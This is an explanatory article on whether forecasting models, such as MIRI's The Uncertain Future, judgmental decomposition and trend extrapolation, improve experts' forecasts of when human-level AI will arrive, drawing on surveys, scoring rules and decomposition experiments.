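# Computational Models as Aids to Expert Forecasts of When Advanced AI Will Arrive, and Whether They Improve Them

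## Why experts' dates for advanced AI are doubted, and how a model is meant to help

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level of ability. People ask most about human-level AI, which is about as capable as people across most intellectual work and which many writers call artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Experts have published such forecasts since the 1950s, often from judgement alone. Other forecasts come from a forecasting model, an explicit calculation that turns stated inputs, such as the price of computing power, into a date or a set of probabilities. An expert can also consult a model while forming a judgement. Luke Muehlhauser suggested this in *When Will AI Be Created?*, a May 2013 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the nonprofit he then directed, which is concerned with risks from advanced AI. After giving several reasons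 to expect little of experts' own dates, he added that aids such as computational models "may help them to improve their performance".

Muehlhauser began by noting that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, expected an AI able to improve itself within one to ten decades, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable. Surveys did not settle the matter, because most had polled people at conferences on human-level AI and similar subjects, who were disproportionately enthusiasts. Muehlhauser thought Donald Michie's survey, published in 1973, was the most representative. Its most common answer was "more than 50 years", which has held up but covers everything from sixty years to several thousand. So nobody had yet shown that a fair sample of experts could date AI's arrival to within a few decades, and research on expertise gave reasons to doubt it,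 chiefly that people forecasting the first arrival of something get no feedback. Forecasting researchers often advise splitting a very uncertain question into parts and estimating each one. A model then combines the estimates. Muehlhauser's example was The Uncertain Future, a simple model from MIRI, and he claimed only that such models may help.

### Why probabilities say more than a date

In 2011 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked 35 people at a conference on machine intelligence to give the years by which they saw a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level AI. Excluding those who thought it might never come, the median answers from the remaining 30 were 2028, 2050 and 2150. Reporting only 2050 would leave out most of this information. Another group could also say 2050 but mean 2045 to 2055, and a government deciding how soon to prepare would want to know how wide the range was.

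A full timeline therefore gives a probability for every year, which forms a rising curve on a graph. Researchers usually build the curve from a few points. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, took three answers from each of 289 machine-learning researchers, fitted a standard smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, and combined the curves. A gamma curve must eventually reach 100%, so it can't allow for the event never happening. But it has an advantage over a single date when the forecast is scored. If an expert thinks an event very likely by 7 July and it happens on 14 July, the single-date forecast fails outright even though the expert was nearly right, while a curve also includes a probability for 14 July.

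A timeline can also be useful without naming a year. Muehlhauser's own, in the MIRI essay, was that nobody should be 70% confident that AI was less than 30 years away, or 70% confident that it was more than 100 years away. The 100-year limit rules out Aaronson's estimate of a few thousand years, if he held that view firmly. Yudkowsky's estimate of one to ten decades is compatible with both limits.

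### Ninety-five predictions and a spreadsheet error

The year before Muehlhauser's essay, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) compared experts' dates with one another in *How We're Predicting AI*. They used 257 published predictions about AI collected by two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later renamed MIRI). Of these, 95 gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI, and Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, rounded down, and the median expert's date from a poll. If a predictor had named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. He left dates unchanged if they were for only a partial AI or for a superintelligent one, and he had to interpret phrases like "within thirty years". This method discards any uncertainty the predictors expressed and depends on one person's interpretation, though he and Kaj Sotala published the data so that others could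 redo the work.

Gaps of fifty years between one expert and another were common. Armstrong and Sotala also found that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years away at the time they were made, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The pattern looked similar for 15 predictions that had already failed, most of them from before the "AI winter", the slump of the 1980s and 1990s. They concluded that expertise did not help in predicting when AI would arrive.

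The comparison between experts and non-experts turned out to be a mistake. Grace (2016) pointed out in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that the public spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" predictions were those labelled "expert authority", meaning that the date came from an expert's unexplained intuition, either the predictor's own or someone else's. The other 33 came from a mix of laypeople and experts who had offered an argument or a model. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and Rodney Brooks, appeared in both groups. When Armstrong regrouped the data by profession, differences appeared. Researchers working specifically on AGI placed 54% of their dates 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else, though each group is small.

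The accidental split is more relevant to model aids than the intended one. It roughly compares dates from expert judgement alone with dates given with some reasoning, and the two sets look alike. If the second set consisted mainly of models, this would be some evidence against Muehlhauser's suggestion. But it also contained philosophical arguments, restatements and unclear cases, and Grace suspected that whether a person gave reasons on a particular occasion was close to random. The comparison is therefore very weak evidence for or against the suggestion.

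Sotala (2016), in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, conceded the error and listed the points he thought still held: experts disagree widely, many past predictions have proved false, and the psychology of expertise suggests that skill at predicting AI should be hard to acquire. Human-level AI can arrive for the first time only once, so if experts' dates lie decades apart, most of them must be wrong. The disagreement doesn't show which ones are wrong, and the dates near the middle could still be about right. It was also impossible in 2012 to measure the accuracy of a forecast for 2035.

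The likeness to the failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks. A forecast could have failed by 2012 only if its date had already passed, so the failures had to be short-range forecasts, whatever the forecasters' skill. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* addresses the larger question of whether people keep predicting AI the same number of years away. It compares statements from before and after 2000 and finds similar distributions, with a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a prediction and the number of years to the predicted date. The handful from before 1980 were more optimistic. Muehlhauser, in a 2016 study for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker, offered a mundane explanation for the clustering. People with no idea when a technology will come may feel that ten years is the soonest defensible answer and that anything beyond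 fifty sounds overconfident, so they choose a number in between.

### What makes a task hard for experts

Sotala's third reason comes from research on which tasks experts can become good at. Armstrong and Sotala compiled a table of task features from a 1992 paper by the psychologist James Shanteau and a 2009 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein. The first two columns below are from Armstrong and Sotala's table, and the third describes what a forecasting model could do about each feature when the task is predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

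| Favours expert skill | Hinders it | Can a model change it? |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback available | Feedback unavailable | In part, through forecasts of nearer events |
| Repetitive tasks | Unique tasks | No |
| Problem decomposable | Problem not decomposable | Yes, if the parts are easier to judge than the whole |
| Decision aids common | Decision aids rare | Yes; a model is such an aid |
| Objective analysis available | Subjective analysis only | In part, where measurements replace impressions |
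| Experts agree on stimuli | Experts disagree on stimuli | In part, by fixing a definition and a set of data |
| Static stimuli | Dynamic stimuli | No, though a model is quick to rerun |
| More predictable problems | Less predictable problems | No |
| Decisions about things | Decisions about behaviour | No |
| Some errors expected | Few errors expected | No need; people already expect errors here |

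Armstrong and Sotala thought only the last row clearly favoured the forecasters. They gave most weight to feedback, which works best when it is immediate. A model can provide a little feedback if it predicts next year's AI test scores as well as the arrival of human-level AI, because the expert can check those scores next year and correct the model's inputs. But accurate short-term predictions do not show that the model is right about the step from test scores to general ability. There are also no past arrivals of human-level AI to fit the model to, so the shortage of feedback hampers its builder as much as an expert working without a model.

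Decomposition, too, depends on the parts being easier to estimate than the whole. The growth of spending on computers is easier to estimate than the date of human-level AI, but the computing power that human-level AI needs may not be. If it isn't, the model only replaces one guess with another, though it does make the guess explicit. Armstrong and Sotala urged forecasters to break the problem up as far as possible and to practise on related tasks that provide feedback.

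Models have the most difficulty with predictability. Armstrong and Sotala distinguished "grind", progress that comes from money and labor, from "insight", progress that requires a new idea. People forecast grind fairly well; video games come out roughly when their makers promise, and decades of engineering have kept computer chips improving at a steady rate. One of their examples of insight was P versus NP, the question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. They observed that mathematicians seldom try to predict when a major problem will be solved, and that any such forecast would need much wider error bars. A forecaster can measure the growth of computing power quite precisely and still not know when someone will solve P versus NP. Forecasts that reason from computing power to human-level AI treat the problem as grind. Armstrong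 and Sotala considered such forecasts credible only if the forecaster had shown that no new insight was needed, and they found that many had not done so.

### Answers that move with the question

Much larger surveys since 2012 have answered the complaint about enthusiasts but exposed another weakness. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues polled 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. They used two definitions of human-level AI. They asked 1,714 respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They asked 774 about "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both groups were told to consider what would be feasible and to ignore whether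 anyone would adopt it.

The pooled answers gave a 50% chance that machines would beat people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that they would be able to do every job by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should already be able to do every job, yet the researchers' dates were 69 years apart. The gap also exceeded sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues could not say what causes it. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about jobs also came after questions about particular workers, such as surgeons and truck drivers, which may have made the obstacles more vivid.

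A smaller change of wording also affects the answers. Half the respondents were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, while the other half were given fixed years and asked for probabilities. Both methods should produce the same curve, but the first group put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away and the second group put it 34 years away. Zhang and colleagues had found the same effect in their 2019 survey, where fixed probabilities made timelines 57% shorter. Experts with a settled view of when AI will arrive would give similar dates under either wording.

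The surveys also asked about dozens of nearer milestones, and some of those forecasts can now be checked. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the 2016 and 2022 rounds with what had happened by 2023. The 2016 panel did well. Its dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six, and only one outcome fell outside its 90% range. The 2022 panel answered the same questions, and its dates were too late for all nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023. That tally is too harsh, because the panel gave no date before 2024, so any milestone reached by 2023 had to count as early. It is harder to excuse that eight of the nine fell outside the panel's 90% range, and that some had been reached before the survey took place. For example, the panel expected a program to beat top poker players in 2027, but one had done so in 2019.

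Alexander's explanation is that respondents were translating how hard a task felt into a number of years. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical expected date moved back by three years. Someone who habitually answers "about six years" will look prescient if the task takes six or seven years, but foolish if asked again just before it is achieved. He adds that many respondents work on a narrow problem such as computer vision and may never have thought about the general question. If he is right, these experts lack a worked-out view of the whole, and a model would at least require them to form one.

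Differing definitions also make it hard to tell how much specialist forecasters disagree. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather keep its automated researchers than a team of the world's best human ones. In the spring, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing panel of experts and practised forecasters, had given a median forecast of 2050 for AGI. According to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean comparison of such forecasts, the panel's definition of AGI requires outperforming the top tenth of experts at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the human cost. That covers more than AI research, so the 23-year gap is partly due to the two forecasts being about different things.

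Experts seem to agree only partly on when advanced AI will arrive. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found them divided on basic questions of timing, with academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading AI companies. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) go further in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND, where they write that colleagues with similar training often reach very different conclusions from the same data. Their review, which AI systems mostly drafted and the researchers checked, offers no new measurement of this disagreement.

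### What it would mean for a model to improve a forecast

Muehlhauser wrote of improving experts' "performance", which most naturally means accuracy, or how close their forecasts come to what happens. The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score. It is the squared difference between the probability the forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. The forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions, and lower is better. Anyone can get 0.25 by answering 50% to every question.

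A forecaster is well calibrated if the events they give an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities.

In an invented example, an expert and a model each forecast whether AI will reach ten milestones within a year, and AI reaches six of them.

| Who forecasts | Probabilities | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 30% for all ten | 0.33 |
| Model alone | 60% for all ten | 0.24 |
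| Average of the two | 45% for all ten | 0.26 |
| Expert with the model | 80% for five milestones, of which four happen; 40% for the other five, of which two happen | 0.20 |

The expert alone expected too little progress and is badly calibrated. The model is perfectly calibrated, since six in ten is 60%, but its output is the same for every milestone and so gives no help in telling the near ones from the far. The expert who has seen the model accepts its overall rate and adds some knowledge of which milestones are close. That forecast is just as well calibrated as the model's and has a better score. (With ten questions, real calibration would be impossible to tell from luck.)

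All four rows are necessary. Suppose the expert with the model had scored 0.28. A study that compared experts only with their own earlier forecasts would report an improvement from 0.33, even though the expert would have scored better by copying the model's 60%. This is plausible because, as Armstrong and Sotala note, simple models made from experts' own criteria often predict better than the experts do. The average belongs in the table because it takes almost no effort to calculate. If an expert spends a week with a model and ends up no more accurate than the midpoint between the model's output and the expert's earlier guess, the week has added no accuracy beyond what averaging would have given.

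Nobody can yet fill in such a table directly for AI timelines, because the event has not happened. When it does, one arrival date will settle all 34 probabilities in a curve that covers every year from 2027 to 2060. Sarma and colleagues count the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Evidence on accuracy has to come from nearer milestones, other technologies and studies of judgement in general, each of which differs in some important way from forecasting when advanced AI will arrive.

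A model can be useful for other reasons that are easier to establish, such as consistency. An expert can read both the probability for 2040 and the year of the 50% point from a single output curve. The two answers will agree, so the gap between 17 and 34 years cannot arise at that stage. It can still arise earlier if the wording of a question affects the inputs. If the model contains a bad assumption, its answers will agree with each other but still be wrong.

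A model also lets people find out where they disagree. Muehlhauser complained in 2016 that almost no forecaster of human-level AI explained their reasoning in enough detail for a critic to identify the number in dispute. In conversation he could sometimes find the apparent cause of a disagreement, such as the weight someone gave to past failures, and even change the person's mind about it, but their date then hardly moved. He suspected that people's dates had never depended on the reasons they gave, and acknowledged that this might be true of his own. With a model, the date is recalculated when an input changes, so an expert who still prefers the old date has to override the output openly.

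## Splitting the forecast into parts and recombining them

The Uncertain Future, the simple model that Muehlhauser gave as his example in the MIRI essay, was a web program that turned a user's beliefs about several separate matters into a probability of human-level AI for each year up to 2070. Seven people built most of it in the summer of 2008, according to the Singularity Institute's *Uncertain Future*, a short description of the software. Five of them presented it at a conference in July 2009, and the institute announced its release that December. The program's *Frequently Asked Questions* defined human-level AI as a system that solves problems, takes the initiative and achieves goals in the real world about as competently as a person, though it could be better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

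The developers complained that futurists usually tell one story about how AI will arrive. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009), in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*, cited psychological research showing that even experts become too confident in a story they can easily picture. In the program, users had to estimate the probability of even the course of events they thought most likely. For many users, that course had less than half of the total probability. A story with five independent steps, each 80% likely, has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

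### From nine questions to a curve

Users answered nine numbered questions, some of them in several parts. Together these covered the following matters.

| Matter | What the user entered |
|---|---|
| Whether human-level AI is possible in principle | One probability |
| How long Moore's law lasts | A year, with a spread around it |
| Computing power needed to model a brain | A best guess and a spread |
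| Money available to the best-funded project | A best guess and a spread |
| When neuroscientists will know enough about the brain | A year and a spread |
| When AI that does not copy the brain will arrive | A year and a spread |
| Nuclear war and other disasters | Yearly rates for 2010 and 2070, each with a spread |
| Methods that make researchers more productive | Dates, scale of use and size of effect |

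The first stage of the calculation dealt with AI made by simulating the human brain in software. According to *A5 Math*, one of the program's technical notes, someone will have built such an AI by a given year if it is possible in principle, the best-funded project can afford a large enough computer, and neuroscience has advanced far enough. The program multiplied the probabilities of these three conditions.

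The program handled the hardware condition separately. It divided the computing power needed by the money available to find how much computing power one dollar must buy. It then worked out, for each year, how likely a dollar was to buy that much.

Suppose a user thinks that modelling a brain takes 10¹⁹ operations a second. For the budget, the user takes an expert view from the page *How much money will be available for the most well-funded neuromorphic AI projects?*, where the developers inferred from a 2007 talk by Peter Voss that investors would spend about as much as the Human Genome Project cost, leaving around $500 million for computers. A dollar must then buy 2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second. If a dollar buys ten times as much as that in 2030, the hardware is probably sufficient, but the estimates of computing power and money are both uncertain. If their standard deviations are one order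 of magnitude (a factor of ten) and half an order of magnitude respectively, their combined standard deviation is √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 orders of magnitude. The tenfold margin is 0.89 standard deviations, which corresponds to an 81% chance of enough hardware. If the user also gives a 90% chance that AI is possible and a 30% chance that neuroscience will be ready by 2030, the forecast for that year is 0.9 × 0.81 × 0.3, or 22%.

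This example treats the price of computing in 2030 as known, but the program projected it from Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The program assumed that computing power per dollar would level off gradually towards a ceiling, which depended on when the user expected Moore's law to end.

For AI that does not copy the brain, users simply entered their own distribution over arrival dates. *A6 Math* acknowledges that the developers did not split this question into parts. The program then calculated the chance that at least one of the two kinds of AI had arrived. If the user in the example gives the second kind a 20% chance by 2030, the combined figure is 0.22 + 0.20 − (0.22 × 0.20), or 38%. Not splitting the question is a serious limitation, because today's leading AI systems are not simulations of a brain. A user who expected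 AI to develop as it has would have got back something close to their own unaided judgement.

The later stages adjusted this curve for faster research and for disasters. *A9 Math* measures progress in "research years", with 100,000 ordinary researchers producing one research year per calendar year. If 10,000 people born through embryo selection join them, each as productive as five ordinary researchers, and other methods raise everyone's output by 20%, the total is equivalent to (100,000 + 50,000) × 1.2 = 180,000 ordinary researchers. Each calendar year then brings 1.8 research years, and AI arrives sooner. The same rule implies that a million researchers achieve in one year what a thousand would achieve in a thousand years, which is hard to believe because many discoveries can only be made after earlier ones.

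For disasters, *A8 Math* combines the user's yearly rates with a fixed but unknown "disaster-proneness" of the world, so a world that is more prone to nuclear war in 2010 than the user expected is also more prone than expected in 2070. The calculation stopped at the first disaster. The final graph, which *A10 Math* explains, showed the chance that either AI or a disaster had disrupted business as usual by each year.

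One user who posted results online got a 70% chance of brain-copying AI by 2070, about a 90% chance of AI of either kind, and about a 48% chance of a disaster that would halt research. The user did not fully endorse these figures. For example, they thought embryo selection might reduce research if parents chose the wrong traits, but the question did not seem designed for that answer.

The trouble came from the fixed structure, which Rayhawk and colleagues called a continuous-time Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram in which arrows run to each variable from the variables that directly affect it, with a rule for calculating each variable's probabilities from the values of the variables that affect it. Here one arrow runs from computing power per dollar to "enough hardware", and another runs from "enough hardware" to "brain-copying AI exists". "Continuous-time" means that a variable can change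 at any moment, as when a war breaks out. Rayhawk and colleagues fixed the arrows in advance, so users could change the numbers but not the diagram.

The program was meant either to produce a forecast from experts' estimates or to show users what their own beliefs implied. The second use is closer to the kind of aid Muehlhauser suggested. Users could also combine the two, because experts' views appeared beside each question. Someone who knew nothing about nuclear risk, for example, could adopt an expert's figure for it and rely on their own judgement elsewhere. A drawback, which the FAQ mentions, is that people who start from a suggested number usually adjust it too little.

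### Why log-normal curves

Most of the inputs were log-normal distributions, which are bell curves on a scale where each step multiplies the quantity by the same amount. Unlike an ordinary bell curve, a log-normal distribution lets a user say that a brain is as likely to need ten times more computing power than their best guess as ten times less.

The developers also had a mathematical reason for using log-normal curves. The sum of many independent quantities tends towards a bell curve, while their product tends towards a log-normal one, so log-normal curves suit a technological quantity that is the product of several uncertain factors. These curves need a lowest possible value, and for dates the developers chose 1950, roughly when serious work on AI began. A best guess of 2040 is then a guess of 90 years. If one standard deviation is a factor of 1.25, the range runs from 72 to 112 years,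 or 2022 to 2062, so it extends further after 2040 than before it.

Users described each curve with only two numbers, a best guess and a spread, because the developers judged that more freedom would complicate the program without making it much more realistic. This meant that users could not enter a curve with two humps, which someone would need if they thought AI would come either within 15 years or not for a century.

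### The case for pieces, and a concession

The FAQ gives two arguments for splitting the question. First, two ways of reaching an answer are better than one. If a user's overall impression is 2100 but the pieces combine to give 2040, at least one date must be wrong, which is useful to know. Second, people may be bad at combining their own beliefs. Someone might have sensible views on computing and neuroscience but put them together badly, in which case using a program to combine them should help.

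But the developers conceded that the overall impression may draw on information that the pieces leave out. An AI researcher might have a sense of how often promising approaches in the field fail, and none of the nine questions asked about that. The Uncertain Future's FAQ says it is less obvious which estimate is better in such a case. The program could not weigh the two, so the user had to decide.

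The FAQ's third argument is that splitting the forecast helps people locate their disagreements. If one person forecasts 2035 and another 2090, they may find after filling in the questionnaire that they disagree only about how much computing power a brain needs.

### What happens when the pieces are not independent

The most important flaw the developers admitted is that the program treated a user's uncertainty about each input as unrelated to their uncertainty about the others. In their example, a working model of the brain would need both more computing power and better brain scans than expected if it had to copy the brain neuron by neuron, while both requirements would fall if a rough copy were enough. A user who is too optimistic about technology in general will also tend to be too optimistic in every answer.

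Suppose a forecast depends on the product of three log-normal factors, each with a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude (a factor of about three). On a logarithmic scale the factors add, so if they are independent, the standard deviation of the total is √(3 × 0.5²), or 0.87 orders of magnitude. If each pair has a correlation of 0.5, each of the three pairs adds 2 × 0.5 × 0.5² = 0.25 to the variance, and the standard deviation rises to √(0.75 + 0.75), or 1.22 orders of magnitude.

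Suppose the product is the computing power that AI needs, and that affordable computing power grows by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year. Dividing the two results by 0.25 converts them to about 3.5 and 4.9 years. The central date stays the same, but the chance that AI arrives more than eight years before that date rises from about 1% to about 5%. A government relying on the 1% figure would greatly underestimate the chance of an early arrival.

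In The Uncertain Future, assuming independence could also shift the central date. Suppose a user gives a 50% chance of enough hardware by 2040 and a 50% chance of enough neuroscience by then. If the two are independent, the chance of having both is 25%. If the uncertainties behind them have a correlation of 0.5, it is 33%, so the program would put brain-copying AI too late. When the program combines the two kinds of AI, the same assumption would make the date too early. If each kind has a 50% chance of existing by 2040, independence gives a 75% chance of at least one, while a correlation of 0.5 gives 67%. The size and direction of the overall error depend on the user's answers.

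Nobody appears to have scored The Uncertain Future's forecasts. Rayhawk and colleagues described it as an early trial with many simplifications, and their paper does not test its accuracy. Forecasts of human-level AI would take a long time to check, but some of the inputs could have been checked much sooner, such as the year in which sequencing a person's genome would first cost $1,000 or less. Without such checks, the evidence on whether splitting makes estimates more accurate comes from experiments on other subjects.

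### Polaroid film, postcards and other experiments

In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, the best-known early test, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) randomly divided 151 students into two halves and asked them questions whose answers the experimenters could look up. One half estimated quantities directly, such as how many packs of Polaroid colour film Americans used in 1970. The other half estimated the parts, which for the film were the US population, the average family size, the share of families with a camera, the share of those cameras that were Polaroids, the number of packs per owner and the share of film that was colour. The experimenters then multiplied or divided these estimates to get a total.

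They measured error as a factor, so an answer half or twice the true value was off by a factor of two. Splitting did worse in only one of 13 comparisons and significantly better in nine. It helped most on the questions the students knew least about. It made almost no difference for the number of American families, which most could guess fairly well. For the weight of tobacco grown in a year, 64% of the direct answers were off by a factor of ten or more, compared with 20% of the split ones.

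The gain varied widely, however. In one group, splitting cut the typical error on tobacco from a factor of 103 to a factor of 2, but in another only from 9 to 6. Even a large improvement could leave the answer useless. When students guessed how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia schools had sent in for a radio contest, splitting reduced one group's typical error from a factor of 831 to a factor of 148.

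The students who did well by estimating parts used a split that someone else had designed. In a small side test, Armstrong and colleagues had 11 students make their own split for two of the problems and compared them with 11 who received a ready-made one. Those who made their own did worse on both problems, though the differences were small enough to be due to chance. An expert who builds a model from scratch also has to make their own split.

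Nineteen years later J. Scott Armstrong, who had led that study, narrowed its conclusion. In *Judgmental Decomposition*, MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) suspected that splitting helps mainly with quantities that are both very large and unfamiliar, because people have little feel for such numbers. (The 1975 article had misprinted the 66.5 million postcards as 66.5 billion, and other papers repeated the figure without anyone objecting.) MacGregor and Armstrong recruited 280 people through a student newspaper and gave them ten problems. The table shows the average factor by which the answers were off.

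| Quantity (US unless stated) | True value | Estimated directly | Estimated in parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a half-dollar coin, inches | 3.71 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Number of presidents | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Immigrants from Argentina per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| Bank failures in 1993 | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area, square miles | 3.5 million | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
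| Pairs of athletic shoes made per year | 23.4 million | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| Car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made per year | 124 million | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Bushels of wheat grown per year, worldwide | 4.2 billion | 45.7 | 6.9 |

Splitting improved estimates for five of the six large quantities, though the gains for shoes and trousers could be due to chance. It made estimates worse for three of the four small quantities. MacGregor and Armstrong reported a roughly twenty-fold improvement for the large quantities, but they got that figure by subtracting one error factor from the other. Dividing them gives a typical improvement of about four-fold, which is still substantial.

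Splitting can backfire, as it did when people estimated the number of Argentine immigrants. They disagreed about each part as widely as about the total, so answering easier questions did not help, and their errors in the parts did not cancel. The typical estimate of the US population was off by a factor of two, though experimenters had assumed everyone would roughly know it. Even small errors compound when they are in the same direction. If two parts are each 20% too high, their product is 44% too high.

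Splitting the estimate into parts reduced overconfidence only slightly. People who estimated directly expected 39% of their answers to fall within 10% of the truth, and 11% did. With parts they expected 33%, and 9% did. The gap narrowed because people became less confident, while their answers were no more often close to the truth. MacGregor and Armstrong advised checking first whether people's estimates of the parts vary less than their estimates of the whole, and estimating the whole directly if they don't. Donald MacGregor's 2001 review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, likewise recommends the method for highly uncertain quantities and warns that multiplying parts is especially sensitive to correlated errors.

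It is unclear which side of this line AI timelines fall on. They are uncertain, but "30 years from now" is a small and familiar number. The Uncertain Future replaced it with questions about quantities such as 10¹⁹ operations a second, so splitting the forecast introduced extreme numbers instead of avoiding them. But growth in computing power reduces the effect of the resulting errors on the date. If computing power keeps growing by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, a tenfold error in estimating the brain's computing power moves the date by only four years.

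Results from other experiments are mixed. MacGregor and Armstrong mention a 1993 experiment by Henrion, Fischer and Mullin in which subjects found the parts easier to estimate than the whole, but splitting made no significant difference to their accuracy or calibration. With splitting, their guesses tended to be too high instead of too low. Researchers who asked people to forecast compound events also found that recombined probabilities were no better calibrated than direct ones.

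Asking for conditional probabilities has worked better. In the two experiments in *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities*, graduate business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by giving one probability assuming a related event was true and another assuming it was false. The second method produced answers that were more accurate, and more consistent when the students took the questionnaire again.

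All of these are puzzles about facts or short-term events. *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* notes that few researchers have compared split forecasts with those of a control group. Among the exceptions it describes, Edmundson (1990) found that people extended a data series more accurately when they estimated its trend, seasonal pattern and random variation separately. Webby, O'Connor and Edmundson (2005) found that estimating the effects of special events separately also improved forecasts when several had disturbed a series at once. Forecasters in both studies had past data to work from, but nobody has such data for the arrival of human-level AI.

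### Conditional trees

The Forecasting Research Institute has tried a form of splitting on AI itself. In *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), experts started from a question about the distant future and looked for earlier events that would change their answer. The result is a simplified Bayes net, like the one in The Uncertain Future, except that the experts choose the parts themselves.

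The study ran from May 2022 to October 2023 with 21 AI experts and a group of highly skilled general forecasters. Its distant question was whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100, so it concerned the danger from AI, not its arrival date. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes how the institute then put this question and the four most informative nearer ones on a public forecasting site. Visitors can also forecast the distant outcome twice for each nearer event, once assuming the event happens and once assuming it doesn't.

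Suppose a forecaster thinks a warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030, and puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% if it appears and 2% if it does not. The overall chance is then (0.2 × 10%) + (0.8 × 2%), or 3.6%. A forecaster who had said 8% before doing this calculation has found an inconsistency, just as a user of The Uncertain Future might. The sign is worth watching for because the forecast should nearly triple if it appears, whereas an event that would move the forecast only from 3.6% to 3.7% is not worth watching for.

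McCaslin and colleagues tested whether this procedure produces informative questions, not whether it makes forecasts more accurate. The Metaculus series stays open until 2100. Forecasters will learn how they did on the nearer questions long before then, but not whether they judged the link to catastrophe correctly.

Splitting a forecast into such questions may also fail to isolate disagreements. In *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, a group worried about AI and a group of sceptics identified fairly different questions as the ones most likely to change their minds. The worried group's top questions were mostly about research on making AI systems behave as intended, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real demonstrations of harmful AI. A member of each group could fill in the same fixed questionnaire without finding where they disagree, because none of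 its questions covered that point. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* offers a partial remedy, which is to enter one's own probabilities into the other person's model. If one's forecast hardly changes, the two people disagree mostly about the numbers they would put into their own models. If it changes a great deal, they disagree about how to split the question, and The Uncertain Future offered only one way to split it.

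## Extending a measured trend, and how such forecasts of technology have fared

The Uncertain Future projected one of its inputs, the price of computing power, by extending Moore's law. A forecaster can extend a trend in AI's abilities the same way and skip most of the other questions. In this method, called trend extrapolation, the forecaster chooses a measure of progress, fits a curve to its past values, decides what level would count as arrival, and finds the year in which the curve reaches that level.

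When a measure doubles at regular intervals, the calculation takes one line:

time until arrival = doubling time × log₂(required level ÷ present level)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. A measure at 10 needs three doublings to reach 80, which takes three years if it doubles every year.

The expert's judgement comes in before the trend is extended, first in choosing what to measure. MIRI pointed out in 2013 that the speed of a single processor stopped following Moore's law in 2004, while the computing power that a dollar could buy kept growing. An expert extending the first trend would have had to move the forecast date for AI back, unlike one using the second. The expert also decides how many years of data to fit, which matters when a trend has recently sped up or slowed down.

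The expert also has to judge what threshold the trend must reach for advanced AI to be possible. The novelist and computer scientist Vernor Vinge based his 1993 forecast of AI on hardware trends, but conceded in a 2003 reprint that sufficient hardware could arrive before anyone had solved the software problem. Finally, the expert has to judge whether the trend will last, and past data provide only limited evidence of that.

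### Computer chess

At the 1989 World Computer Chess Championship, David Levy asked participants when a program would defeat the human world champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. MIRI reports answers from 43 participants. One said 1997, 13 gave years from 1992 to 1995, 28 said 1998 or later (including 11 who said 2010 or later), and one said it would never happen. The median answer was therefore between 1998 and 2009.

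These people knew computer chess well, and programs had been improving steadily for two decades. The futurist Ray Kurzweil extrapolated that trend in a 1990 book and, by MIRI's account, got the date almost exactly right.

Chess suits this method unusually well because ratings put people and programs on one scale, which made the champion's strength an obvious threshold. The trend beat most of the experts in this case, but people retell the forecast because it succeeded, and they leave out forecasters who extended a trend and were wrong. This one case therefore can't show how often trends beat most experts.

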